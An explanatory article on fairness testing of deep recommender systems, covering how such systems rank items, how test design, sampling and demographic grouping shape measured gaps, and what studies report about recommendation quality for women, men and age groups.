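# Fairness Testing of Deep Recommender Systems Across Demographic Groups: Recommendation Quality, Popularity Alignment and Diversity

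## What a deep recommender does and what a fairness test asks of it

A recommender system selects a few items for each user from a catalogue too large to look through. Streaming services use recommenders to suggest films or songs, shops use them to suggest products, and social networks use them to order the posts in a feed. In a deep recommender system, a neural network scores the items for each user, and the system shows the highest-scoring ones. Engineers usually judge such a system by its average accuracy over all users. Fairness testing also compares demographic groups, such as women and men or younger and older people, to find out whether some get worse recommendations than others.

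### How a recommender builds a list

Most large systems work in stages, because a network elaborate enough to rank items well is too slow to run over a whole catalogue at every request. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* gives the example of YouTube, where the first stage cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands. In a typical system, a second model then scores the remaining items and selects around ten to display. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the site's two neural networks and calls this two-stage split "classic".

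The first stage is called recall, retrieval or candidate generation. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes its standard form, the two-tower model. One network turns what the platform knows about a user into a vector (a row of numbers), and another turns each item into a vector of the same length. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives a similarity score, and the items with the highest scores go forward as candidates.

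The ranking network then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that the user will click on it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FAIRREC*, write this probability as p_ij for user i and item j. The k items with the highest values, in descending order, form the recommendation list. The user features they describe include sensitive attributes such as gender and age, so the network may use these directly. Live services often predict more than clicks. According to the public documentation of X's "For You" feed (X, 2026), its ranking model estimates the probabilities of fifteen reactions, from likes and replies to blocking the author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for blocks, mutes and reports, then adds the results and sorts the posts by the total. Some systems add a last stage, re-ranking, which can remove items the user has disliked or make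 the list more varied.

Several companies have begun to merge the stages. *TGR* (2026) describes the staged cascade as the industry's shared blueprint for a decade and lists systems that now replace some or all of it. At Yandex Music, *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) replaced more than 15 candidate generators, a preliminary ranker and a final ranker with one model, and active users rose by 1.41% in a live experiment. *OneTrans-V2* (ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, 2026) runs all the stages of a large shopping recommender on a single network. A fairness test that examines only the finished list works for both staged and merged systems. A test of the ranking network alone would miss a recall stage that works badly for one group, even though items dropped at recall can never reach the list.

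### History, training data and test data

The system bases all of these predictions on the user's history, the record of what that person has done on the platform. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, distinguishes explicit feedback, such as a star rating, from implicit feedback, such as a click or a purchase, from which the system must infer a preference. Most platforms collect mainly implicit feedback.

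To evaluate a recommender without live users, researchers split the recorded interactions into training data, from which the network learns, and test data, which they hold back. Guo and colleagues hold back the last item each user responded to positively. The trained system does well for a user if it places that item near the top of the user's list.

The procedure is easy to run and repeat, but it has a known weakness. Evaluators usually count every item a user never rated or clicked on as irrelevant, as Rampisela explains, but the user may never have come across it. The scores therefore understate how good the recommendations are. If one group leaves sparser records than another, the understatement may differ between them, and part of a measured gap may come from the records rather than from the recommendations.

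### The feedback loop

Recommenders also produce much of the data they later learn from. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes a loop in which the platform collects data from users, a model learns from that data, and users' reactions to the model's output become the next round of data. Operators retrain regularly, often daily. People can react only to what they see, so items that the system never shows to a group get no clicks from that group. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that this skews the test data as well as the training data. A system can then look accurate partly because its earlier recommendations determined what the test data contain.

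The feedback loop can make a demographic group's small disadvantage grow. If the model predicts a group's preferences poorly, its members get less relevant lists, respond to them less often and so supply less data for the next round of training. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate a related effect with a simulated platform of 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in the other. At each step, a member of the smaller group has a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation, and a member of the larger group has a 50% chance. Users who receive nothing leave, and the newcomers who replace them resemble those who remain. In this deliberately simple example, a modest difference in service is enough to make a nearly even population drift until one group dominates.

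In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) trained a recommender on about a million real film ratings from MovieLens. They let simulated users pick films from its lists, added the picks to the users' profiles and retrained it, for 20 rounds. With all three algorithms they tried, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds. Women, a minority in this data set, ended up further from their original mix of genres than men did, and closer to the mix of the whole population, which men's ratings dominate. The simulated users chose films only by their position in the list, so the results show how profiles change when people pick whatever is near the top, but don't establish that anyone's taste changed.

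In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated the loop on data from online retail and music streaming. They found that heavier use of recommendations may widen what each individual consumes, while demand across all users often concentrates on popular items. How strong the concentration is, and where it appears, depends on the model and the domain. A fairness test therefore needs to measure whether a loop has harmed a particular group on a particular platform.

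### Fair to whom

A recommender affects both the people who receive its lists and the people who made or sell the items. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, give an example of each. A job site that mainly suggests lower-paid work to certain demographic groups may be unfair to its users, and a music service that mostly promotes famous artists may be unfair to lesser-known ones, whose income depends on being heard. Researchers call the first concern user-side fairness and the second item-side fairness. A system can have one without the other. For example, a music service could please every group of listeners equally well with songs by the same hundred stars. Recommendation quality, popularity alignment and diversity, as Guo and colleagues use them, all measure what users receive.

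User-side fairness can also be individual or group. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment, but "similar" is hard to define, and Rampisela finds no agreement on how to do so. Guo and colleagues call the idea "rather tricky to use" because almost any two people in a personalised system differ in ways that ought to affect their lists. Group fairness requires that groups receive similar results on a chosen measure. This is much easier to check, because a tester can compute the measure for every user, average it within each group and compare the averages. However, the averages don't show differences within a group.

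A small calculation shows why the comparison is worth making. The MovieLens data that Mansoury and colleagues used cover 4,331 men and 1,709 women. Suppose we test two recommenders on these people and score each by the share of users whose list contains the film they watched next. The percentages in this example are invented.

| | Men (4,331) | Women (1,709) | All users (6,040) |
|---|---|---|---|
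| System A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| System B | 76% | 55% | 70% |

The systems are equally good on overall average, but in system B a woman is 21 percentage points less likely than a man to find her next film. If an engineer adjusted system B so that the men's figure rose by four points and the women's fell by eight, the overall figure would rise by 0.6 points, which would appear as an improvement in a report on average accuracy. Smaller groups can lose even more without anyone noticing. If the score for a group of 60 people dropped from 70% to 20%, the average over all 6,040 users would change by only half a point.

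Training can have the same effect. Men supplied about 754,000 of the MovieLens ratings and women about 246,000, so if a model is trained to minimise average error over all ratings, reducing the average error per rating for men lowers the overall error about three times as much as the same reduction for women. Removing gender from the input does not solve the problem, because viewing history and other features can carry much of the same information.

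A test can show that older users get worse recommendations, but deciding whether that gap is wrong takes a moral argument. Deldjoo and colleagues reviewed more than 160 publications and found that most do not state the moral claim behind their measure. Equal results are only one possible standard. Rampisela cites an argument that paying subscribers should get better recommendations than people who use a service for free.

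### Fairness as something to test

Software engineers test a program by writing down what it should do, running it and looking for cases where it does something else. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, applied this approach to discrimination by software, and the field grew quickly afterwards. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, surveyed 100 papers and provided the usual definitions. A fairness bug is any imperfection in a system that makes it violate the fairness conditions it should meet. Fairness testing is any activity designed to reveal such bugs by running the system. Group fairness typically requires the difference between groups to stay below a threshold, which someone has to choose in advance.

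Every test also needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether the result is right. A calculator's answer to 2 + 2 can be checked on its own, but in fairness testing, as Chen and colleagues point out, the oracle has to consider the outputs for several groups together. Poor recommendation lists are common, and they become evidence of unfairness only when they turn up more often in one group than in another. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) places the choice of condition and oracle before the system is run, and names choosing a suitable fairness measure for each domain as one of the difficulties. Repair and continued monitoring come after the test.

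Testers often have only black-box access, meaning they can query a system and read its answers but cannot inspect its workings. FairRec, the testing tool that Guo and colleagues built for deep recommenders, needs only this access to the model, so the same test works on any architecture, including the merged models at Yandex and ByteDance. But a black-box result shows the size of a gap, not its cause. The tester also needs data about the users, especially their demographic attributes and histories, which an outsider may find harder to get than access to the model.

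### Why tests for classifiers do not carry over

Much of the earlier work on fairness testing concerned classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Chen and colleagues use credit scoring as their example. One common requirement, statistical parity, is that equal proportions of men and women receive a good score. Another, equalized odds, is that men and women whose credit really is good have the same chance of a good score, and likewise for men and women whose credit is bad. Both requirements assume an outcome that every applicant would want, and equalized odds also assumes a correct answer for each applicant.

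A recommender has no outcome that is favourable for every user, and no single correct list for each user. A horror film is a good recommendation for one viewer and a poor one for another, so requiring every group to see every film equally often would defeat the purpose of personalising. The test data contain an item that the user chose, but dozens of others might have suited them equally well.

Accuracy also leaves out things that users care about. A user may be likely to click on each of five nearly identical thrillers and still find the list dull, a problem that can't be detected by judging each item separately. Guo and colleagues conclude that a recommender needs several measures, and they group theirs into three families.

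Recommendation quality, the measure closest to ordinary accuracy, is how well the system ranks items the user chose above those the user did not choose. Popularity alignment compares the popularity of the recommended items with that of the items in the user's history. Alignment is poor when someone who watches obscure documentaries is recommended only blockbusters, and Guo and colleagues connect this mismatch with the Matthew effect, the tendency of popular items to attract ever more attention. Intra-list diversity measures how much the items in one list differ from each other; a low value can be a sign of an echo chamber, in which a person keeps receiving similar items.

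Higher recommendation quality is better, and so is a smaller mismatch in popularity. Diversity is harder to interpret, because a listener who wants only baroque organ music is not well served by variety. A group with many such listeners could have the least diverse lists and still be well served.

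## Setting up a test: attributes, groups, data and candidate items

Before comparing groups on any measure, a tester has to decide who belongs to which group, which records to use and which items the system can choose from. These decisions can widen, hide or reverse a gap between groups. FairRec takes a trained model, user and item data, a list of sensitive attributes and a measure as inputs. Guo and colleagues' experiments with it illustrate what each choice involves.

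### From attributes to groups

FairRec takes the Cartesian product of the attributes' values, so each combination of values defines one group. MovieLens records two genders, seven age bands and 21 occupations, which gives 294 possible intersectional groups, such as women aged 25 to 34 who work in health care. Every user belongs to exactly one group.

The number of groups grows quickly with each added attribute. BlackFriday, a set of shop purchases from the data-sharing site Kaggle, has the same three attributes as MovieLens and adds three types of city, five lengths of residence and two marital statuses. These additions multiply the number of groups by 30, from 294 to 8,820. There are only 5,889 customers, so at least 2,931 groups are empty.

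| Data set | Users | Items | Attributes | Possible groups | Users per possible group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 6,040 | 3,883 | gender, age, occupation | 294 | 20.5 |
| LFM360K (music listening) | 260,000 | 140,000 | gender, age, country | 53,058 | 4.9 |
| BlackFriday (shop purchases) | 5,889 | 3,566 | gender, age, occupation, type of city, years in the city, marital status | 8,820 | 0.7 |
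| Amazon (electronics purchases) | 175,878 | 29,391 | number of interactions, total spending, highest price paid | 1,000 | 176 |

The choice of attributes strongly affects the result. Guo and colleagues measured one model on MovieLens by AUC, the probability that the model scores an item the user chose above one the user did not. The gap between men and women was only 0.0021. When they split users by gender and age, the largest gap between any two groups was 0.0324, and adding occupation raised it to 0.2537. Finer groups can expose a problem that affects, say, older women but neither women nor older people in general. They also contain fewer people, so their averages are noisier.

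The Amazon groups are based on purchases, not demographics. The data contain no personal information about customers, so Guo and colleagues grouped them by how often they bought, how much they spent and the highest price they paid, with ten levels for each. Non-demographic groups can be worth testing. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, give the example of a recommender of scientific papers that works very well for computer science and poorly for Nordic studies. But the Amazon gaps are between heavy and light customers, so they are not evidence about women, older people or any nationality. Some gap is also expected, because the model has little data to learn from when a customer has made few purchases.

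### The models and the lists they produce

Guo and colleagues tested four neural networks that predict clicks. All four convert features such as a user's age or a film's genre into vectors, and they differ mainly in how they combine them:

- Wide&Deep, which Google used to recommend apps in its Play store, joins a simple linear model that memorises particular combinations of features to a deep network that generalises to new ones.
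- DeepFM replaces the linear part with a factorization machine, a model that learns how each pair of features interacts.
- DCN, short for Deep & Cross Network, multiplies features together in successive layers, so that later layers represent combinations of more features.
- FGCNN uses a convolutional network, a type best known from image recognition, to create new features, and passes these to a deep network together with the original ones.

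The models have similar overall accuracy on the three data sets with demographic attributes, so this measure alone gives almost no reason to prefer one model to another. Their AUC ranges from 0.914 to 0.921 on MovieLens, from 0.921 to 0.929 on LFM360K and from 0.957 to 0.960 on BlackFriday. The gap is larger on Amazon, where FGCNN reaches 0.959 and the other models range from 0.926 to 0.933.

To test a model, Guo and colleagues mix each user's held-back last item with 49 random items the user has never interacted with, and have the model score all 50. The five highest-scoring items form the recommendation list. A model that guessed at random would put the held-back item on the list 10% of the time.

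The experiments use random items as candidates, so they test only the ranking network. In a live system, the recall stage would pick the candidates, and most of them would be plausible choices for the user.

### Why random candidates distort the result

Most of a film catalogue would not interest someone who watches French crime films, so a model can easily rank the right film above 49 randomly chosen ones. Hidasi and Czapp, in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023), call this kind of sampling a common and severe flaw. Measures of recommendation quality depend on the top few positions, so a small sample can represent the full catalogue only if it contains the strong competitors that would occupy those positions.

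Krichene and Rendle (2021), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, worked out the size of the distortion. Suppose a model would place the user's item at position r among all n items. A randomly drawn item then ranks above it with probability (r − 1)/(n − 1). With m random items, the expected position in the small set is 1 + m(r − 1)/(n − 1). Applying their formula to 3,883 films and 49 random draws gives these chances:

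| Position among all 3,883 films | In a top five from the full catalogue? | Chance of a place in the top five of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | almost 100% |
| 100 | no | 99% |
| 300 | no | 68% |
| 1,500 | no | almost 0% |

The sampled test gives almost the same score to a film at position 3 as to one at position 100, although only the first would appear on a real list of five. This can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose the film a viewer watches next is at position 100 for every older viewer, while for younger viewers it is at position 3 half the time and at position 1,500 the other half. Lists of five drawn from the full catalogue would include that film for half of the younger viewers and none of the older ones. The sampled test would give older viewers a score of 99% and younger viewers 50%, so the tester would wrongly report that younger viewers are disadvantaged.

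Krichene and Rendle show the same reversal for whole systems with three invented recommenders and 10,000 items. They score each recommender by one divided by the position of the right item, averaged over five cases. On the full catalogue, the best recommender scores 0.101 and the other two score 0.010. When the right item is ranked against only 99 random items, the same recommender scores lowest, at 0.325, while the other two score 0.336 and 0.630. Repeating the sampling does not correct this, because the error is a systematic bias. In their experiment with real MovieLens data, sampling would have ranked the worst recommender first.

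AUC does not have this bias, because it falls by the same amount for every position lost, so its expected value is the same in a small sample as in the full catalogue. FairRec's two other quality measures, MRR and NDCG, are affected because they give extra weight to the top positions. But AUC is a weaker measure for short lists, since a move from position 101 to 100 counts as much as a move from 2 to 1. Even an AUC of 0.92 on MovieLens means that about 8% of the other films, roughly 300, score above the one the user chose.

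Testers can correct sampled scores by converting an item's position in the small set into an estimated position in the full catalogue. With 49 draws from MovieLens, however, each step in the small set corresponds to 79 positions in the catalogue, which is too coarse for a list of five. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, call this a "blind spot" of basic sampling, where estimates for short lists can remain far from the true values. Krichene and Rendle found that corrected scores identify the better system more often but vary more from draw to draw, which would be a particular problem for groups of 20 people. They advise avoiding sampling where possible.

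Testers usually sample candidate items to reduce computation. Hidasi and Czapp mention a test on the shopping data set Rees46 that needs 887,369 lists of 172,756 items each, or about 153 billion scores. Scoring every film for every user on MovieLens takes about 23 million, so a tester could easily have used the full catalogue there.

Choosing candidates at random also affects the measures of popularity and diversity. A MovieLens user's list can contain only films from a random sample of 50, or 1.3% of the catalogue. If a model would recommend the same blockbusters to everyone from the full catalogue, few of them will be in each sample, so its lists will look more varied and less dominated by hits than the lists real users would get.

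Ranking the full catalogue does not remove exposure bias, which arises because people can interact only with items they have come across. Pereira, Said and Santos (2025), in *On the Reliability of Sampling Strategies in Offline Recommender Evaluation*, treat exposure bias and sampling bias as separate problems that can combine. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, checked how much conventional tests can be trusted despite exposure bias. They ranked about a hundred model configurations by conventional test scores and again by much fuller feedback from users, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

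On MovieLens, the fuller feedback came from 51 people who had judged a broad pool of films. For lists of ten, agreement with the films they were very interested in reached 0.26 with the full catalogue and 0.29 with 1,000 candidates sampled by popularity. For lists of 100, the full catalogue gave the highest agreement, 0.43. On KuaiRec, where 1,411 people watched nearly all of 3,327 short videos, agreement was negative for every design, so the models that looked best in the conventional test tended to be the worst by the fuller one. The paper suggests that the lack of time order in KuaiRec and the use of viewing time as a rating may have contributed. Full ranking is still the safer default for short lists, though the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. The 51 judges are too few to repeat the check for separate demographic groups.

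### Splitting by user or by date

Leave-one-out splitting holds back each person's last item for testing. Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Split*, examined 75 papers on recommenders that predict a user's next item and found that 77.3% use this method. It keeps every user in the test, which suits a comparison of many small groups. But people stop using a service at different times. If one person's last rating dates from 2000, the model may have learned from other people's ratings from 2002, which no live system could do. Random splitting is worse because the model may also learn from what the same person watched later.

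A global time split avoids both leaks. The tester picks one date, trains on everything before it and tests on what follows. This leaves fewer users to test in each group. When Gusak and colleagues placed the date after 90% of the MovieLens ratings, only 1,210 of the 6,040 users had any later activity to test, or about four people per group instead of 20. The loss may also be uneven across groups. If poor recommendations drive members of one group away early, the test will mainly cover those who were satisfied enough to stay.

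Gusak and colleagues found that the median time between a MovieLens user's consecutive ratings is zero seconds, because people rated long series of films in one sitting. The last film in such a series may be one the person saw years before, so a test that holds it out is closer to predicting a randomly chosen film than to predicting what the person will watch next.

The choice of split can change which model performs best. Gusak and colleagues used the most realistic procedure as their reference, with the model predicting each interaction after the cut-off date in turn. Across their data sets, model rankings from leave-one-out had an average Kendall's tau of 0.71 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.91 for a time split that tests one random later item per user. They compared models rather than groups, so it remains unclear how much the choice of split would change a demographic gap.

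Many researchers also remove users with few interactions before they split the data. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, surveyed 517 papers and found that filtering by number of interactions is the most common form of data preparation. If one group has fewer recorded interactions per user than another, the filter removes more of its members and leaves those whose behavior is easiest to predict.

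### What the demographic labels can support

MovieLens users entered their own gender, age and occupation, and nobody checked the answers. Random errors in such labels make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a system scores 70% for men and 60% for women, and the groups are the same size, with a fifth of each mislabelled. The people labelled as men then average 68% and those labelled as women 62%, so a true gap of ten points appears as six.

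The recorded categories also limit what a test can detect. With only two genders on record, a test cannot show how the system serves anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. The highest MovieLens age band covers everyone aged 56 and over. If people over 75 made up a tenth of that band and their score fell by 30 points, the band's average would fall by only three. LFM360K divides users too finely. Its 53,058 groups equal 2 × 111 × 239, which probably means two genders, 111 single-year ages and 239 countries. If so, neighbouring ages count as separate groups, and some of the ages must be false, since few listeners are toddlers or over 100.

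Guo and colleagues removed LFM360K records with missing values, which reduced the number of users from 360,000 to 260,000. This step is common and convenient, but people who leave their age or gender blank may differ from those who fill it in, and the test doesn't measure how well the system serves the users who were removed. A tester could instead keep "not stated" as a separate value, so that these users also form groups.

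Some data sets, like the Amazon one, have no demographic labels. MovieLens dropped them from its later, larger releases, including the one with 32 million ratings that Parajuli and colleagues used. Fairness researchers therefore keep using the version with a million ratings, whose users joined the site in 2000.

A tester without labels could try to infer them, for example from first names or viewing histories. Inference from histories is especially risky because its errors are systematic. A woman whose taste resembles that of most men in the data is likely to be labelled a man. If the recommender also serves such women badly, their low scores will lower the men's average instead of the women's, and the test could miss a large gap. With even a small sample of users who state their own gender, the tester could measure how often the inferred labels are wrong and whether the errors coincide with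 poor recommendations.

### Older and newer models

The four models in the FairRec experiments date from 2016 to 2019. Many newer recommenders treat a user's history as an ordered sequence and predict the next item. SASRec and BERT4Rec do this with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Gusak and colleagues tested both, but only for accuracy. Fairness researchers have also studied recommenders built on language models. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) cites CFaiRLLM, an evaluation of how such systems treat different users.

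Newer models are not always more accurate on the usual data sets. *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) compared a simple graph method with trained sequential and generative recommenders, using a global time split. The simple method found the most held-out items on all six data sets except MovieLens. A tester can apply FairRec to any of these systems, but Guo and colleagues measured gaps in only four models, so their results cannot replace a test of a different one.

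## Measuring gaps in recommendation quality

FairRec offers AUC, MRR and NDCG as scores for recommendation quality. All three depend on where the model ranked the item the user chose. They penalize low ranks by different amounts, so the choice of score can change which group appears worse off.

### Three ways to score a list

Guo and colleagues' test uses N = 50 candidate items per user and recommendation lists of k = 5 items. Let r be the rank of the user's one held-back item when the model sorts all the candidates by score.

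AUC, short for area under the curve, is the share of the other candidates that score below the held-back item:

AUC = (N − r) / (N − 1)

The reciprocal rank is one divided by the item's position, or zero if the item is not on the list. MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, is the average of this number over a group's users:

reciprocal rank = 1/r if r ≤ k, and 0 otherwise

When a user has several held-back items, only the first one to appear on the list counts, according to *Top-N Accuracy Metrics* in the documentation for LensKit, an open-source toolkit for recommender experiments.

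NDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, can count several items and give some of them more weight than others. It starts from a sum over the positions a = 1 to k:

DCG = Σ (2^rel_a − 1) / log2(a + 1)

Here rel_a is the relevance of the item at position a, for example 1 if the user chose it and 0 if not. NDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible list, so it lies between 0 and 1. With a single held-back item, the best possible list has that item first and a DCG of 1. NDCG is then 1/log2(r + 1) if the item is at position r and 0 if it is not on the list.

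Take three users whose held-back items end up in positions 1, 3 and 20:

| | Position of the item | AUC | Reciprocal rank | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second user | 3 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Third user | 20 (not on the list) | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

If the third user's item dropped to position 50, the average AUC would fall to 0.65. MRR and NDCG would stay the same, because the item would still be missing from the list the user sees.

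### Why the scores can disagree about two groups

Moving an item from first to second place costs 0.50 in reciprocal rank, 0.37 in NDCG and only 0.02 in AUC. Groups with different patterns of success can therefore change places when the tester changes the measure. Here are three invented groups:

| Group | Position of the held-back item | AUC | MRR | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first for 60% of users, 40th for the rest | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
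| B | second for everyone | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| C | fourth for everyone | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Group A does better than groups B and C by MRR and worse than both by AUC. By NDCG, it does better than C but worse than B. All of these results are correct. Group A's many first places raise its MRR, while the 40% of its users whose item is far down the list sharply lower its AUC.

The right measure depends on how people use the system. MRR suits a speaker that plays one song at a time, because a good song ranked second is of little use there. NDCG suits a row of five films that a viewer takes in at a glance. AUC describes the whole ranking, most of which the user never sees. It is best to choose the measure before seeing the results, because a tester who chooses afterward can often make a gap look larger or smaller.

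### The NDCG formula in FairRec

NDCG normally compares the model's list with what users chose. The *nDCG metric* documentation page for Keras, a widely used machine-learning library, describes the usual procedure, in which the true relevance labels supply the gains and the model's predicted scores determine only the order of the items.

Guo and colleagues print the formula with p(v_a) in place of rel_a. They define p(v_a) as the model's own prediction for the item at position a, so the sum no longer includes the user's choice. If "the ideal list" in the denominator means the same five items in their best order, every user scores exactly 1 and every gap between groups is zero, because the model has already sorted its list by predicted score.

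The ideal list could also mean five items that the model gives a 100% chance of a click, in which case the formula measures the model's confidence. Suppose the model predicts a 90% chance of a click for every film it shows to younger users, who want none of them. Their score would be 2^0.9 − 1, or 0.87. If the model predicted 50% for every film it showed to older users, they would score only 0.41, even if every list contained the film they watched next. Such a score could help a developer find groups for which the model's predictions are uncertain, but it could not show whether the recommendations were good. A model that made confident but wrong predictions for one group would pass the test.

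The published results suggest that the software computed something else. Elliot, another open-source toolkit for evaluating recommenders, uses observed hits as the gain but divides by the DCG of a list in which all k items are hits. For k = 5 this divisor is 2.95, so a user with only one held-back item can score at most 0.34. Guo and colleagues' figures fit this version well. In all 16 combinations of model and data set, the largest NDCG gap is between 0.30 and 0.36 times the largest MRR gap, and there would be no reason to expect such a consistent ratio if NDCG measured confidence.

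The figures don't fit the ordinary one-item version of NDCG. For Wide&Deep on the BlackFriday data, the largest MRR gap is 0.8154. This implies an ordinary NDCG gap of at least 0.64 between the same two groups, wherever the items were on the lists, but the published figure is 0.2730. FairRec's NDCG gaps therefore probably reflect what users chose, but on a scale that ends at 0.34. A reader who assumes that the scale ends at 1 will think the gaps are about a third of their real size. FairRec is open source, so testers can check the NDCG function, and replace it if necessary, before they rely on it.

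### Measuring errors in predicted ratings

AUC, MRR and NDCG judge the order of the items. Some recommenders predict a rating for each item instead, such as 3.5 stars out of five, and a tester can then compare the errors. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, proposed four ways to do this. For each item, subtract a group's average actual rating from its average predicted rating. Call the result e_W for women and e_M for men. Each measure is an average over all the items:

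- Value unfairness averages |e_W − e_M|. It is large when the system overrates items for one group and underrates them for the other.
- Absolute unfairness averages the difference between |e_W| and |e_M|, ignoring the direction of the errors.
- Underestimation unfairness compares only how far the predictions are too low.
- Overestimation unfairness compares only how far they are too high.

Suppose a system that recommends university courses predicts ratings half a point too low for women and half a point too high for men. Value unfairness is then 1, underestimation and overestimation unfairness are both 0.5, and absolute unfairness is 0. Yao and Huang consider underestimation most important where a missed recommendation does the most harm, such as when a gifted student never hears of a course. Overestimation matters more when people have to spend a lot of time on each suggestion.

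They reject equal average predictions as a goal, because women and men may really like different things.

The four measures can miss errors because they average them within each group before comparing groups. If a film's predicted rating is two points too high for one woman and two points too low for another, the errors cancel out. The measures can also register unfairness that users would never notice. If a system underrated every film by half a point for women, their lists would stay the same because the order of the films would not change. For a system that shows a short list, NDCG is usually closer to what people experience.

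### Evidence from films and music

Researchers first looked for these gaps in older kinds of recommender. In *The Demographics of Cool*, Ekstrand and Pera (2017) used MovieLens ratings and the music listening records of 359,347 Last.fm users. They tested algorithms including a list of the most popular items and methods that look for similar users or items. Several algorithms gave moderately higher MRR to the dominant demographic groups, and the average MRR over all users followed that of the largest group most closely.

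Even small differences could affect which system an engineer chooses. On Last.fm, a method based on similar items worked better for some age groups when it used play counts, and for others when it only considered whether someone had played an artist at all.

The following year, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) published a fuller study, *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, again using film and music data. They found demographic differences in recommendation quality in both. Larger groups got better recommendations in some cases but not all.

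Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, repeated and extended the study. They found that recommendation quality fell steadily with age, was lower for women than for men, and was higher for people from countries with many users in the data.

The study used the Kruskal-Wallis test to check whether chance could explain the differences. The test ranks all users by score and checks whether the members of one group rank higher than they would if group membership made no difference. It suits recommender scores, many of which are exactly zero, because it does not require a bell-shaped distribution.

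The difference between women and men was statistically significant by NDCG but not by MRR. When each user has one held-back item and the lists are equally long, the two measures rank users in the same order, so this test would give the same result for both. The results can differ when users have several held-back items, because MRR counts only the first hit. One possible explanation is that the first good recommendation came about equally early for women and men, but women's lists contained fewer good recommendations after it.

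Significance also depends on the number of users. Suppose individual NDCG scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. With as many men and women as MovieLens has, a gap has to exceed about 0.022 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 260,000 listeners, 70% of them men, about 0.003 would be enough. Because a test can detect gaps too small for anyone to notice in a large music data set and miss gaps that matter in a small film data set, it is important to report the size of a gap along with the test result.

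Smaller demographic groups do not always get worse recommendations. In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) reran eight published methods for reducing unfairness, along with the recommenders they were meant to improve, several of which were neural networks. They compared women with men and younger with older users, on MovieLens and on a Last.fm data set of 268 people. When everything was tested the same way, the minority group sometimes got better recommendations, so a tester who checks only whether minorities do worse could miss such a gap.

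### Results for newer recommenders

Recent results for neural recommenders show how much the choice of measure matters. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) studies how an outsider could make a recommender less fair, and also reports scores from before any attack. The systems include LightGCN, a network that passes information along the links between users and the items they have interacted with, and NCF, which uses a neural network to match users with items.

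| System and data | Measure | Men | Women | Men's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, MovieLens | NDCG | 0.0606 | 0.0587 | 3% |
| LightGCN, MovieLens | precision | 0.0202 | 0.0181 | 12% |
| NCF, Last.fm | NDCG | 0.2464 | 0.2444 | 1% |
| NCF, Last.fm | precision | 0.1085 | 0.0906 | 20% |

Precision is the share of recommended items that the user chose. For NCF on Last.fm, women and men have almost equal NDCG, but men's precision is 20% higher, probably because they have more items in the test data. A user with more test items can get more hits on a list of fixed length. NDCG corrects for this by comparing each list with the best one possible for that user.

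The F1 scores in the same results support this explanation. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of a user's held-back items that the list contains. The published figures imply a recall of roughly 31% for both women and men. Precision alone shows a large gap between the two groups, but much of that gap comes from the amount of test data.

Researchers have also tested recommenders built on large language models. *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness* (2024) found little difference between women and men. The most noticeable gap, 0.0339 in favour of men, had a p-value of 0.425, meaning that a gap at least that large would turn up in about 42% of such tests if the system treated both groups alike. A larger test might still find a small gap. Differences between age groups were more pronounced and grew as the prompt included more examples.

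Age is a concern in both the older and the newer studies, while the results for gender vary with the system, the data and the measure. The studies differ too much to show whether gaps have shrunk as recommenders have improved.

### Why some groups get worse recommendations

The simplest explanation is group size. A model that minimises its average error learns most from whoever supplies the most data, as the MovieLens example at the start showed. The advantage for listeners from well-represented countries fits this explanation. So does an experiment described in a review by Boratto and colleagues, in which Ekstrand and colleagues retrained the recommenders on a sample of the training data with equally many interactions from women and men. The gap between women and men shrank. But this method discards some of the majority's data, so a gap can also shrink because the majority gets worse recommendations.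 A tester should look at both groups' scores as well as the difference.

Balancing the data does not always help. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) fine-tuned an existing language model by training it further on recommendation data. Using equal amounts of data from women and men did not reduce the differences between them and lowered overall quality. The results for age were mixed and depended on the measure.

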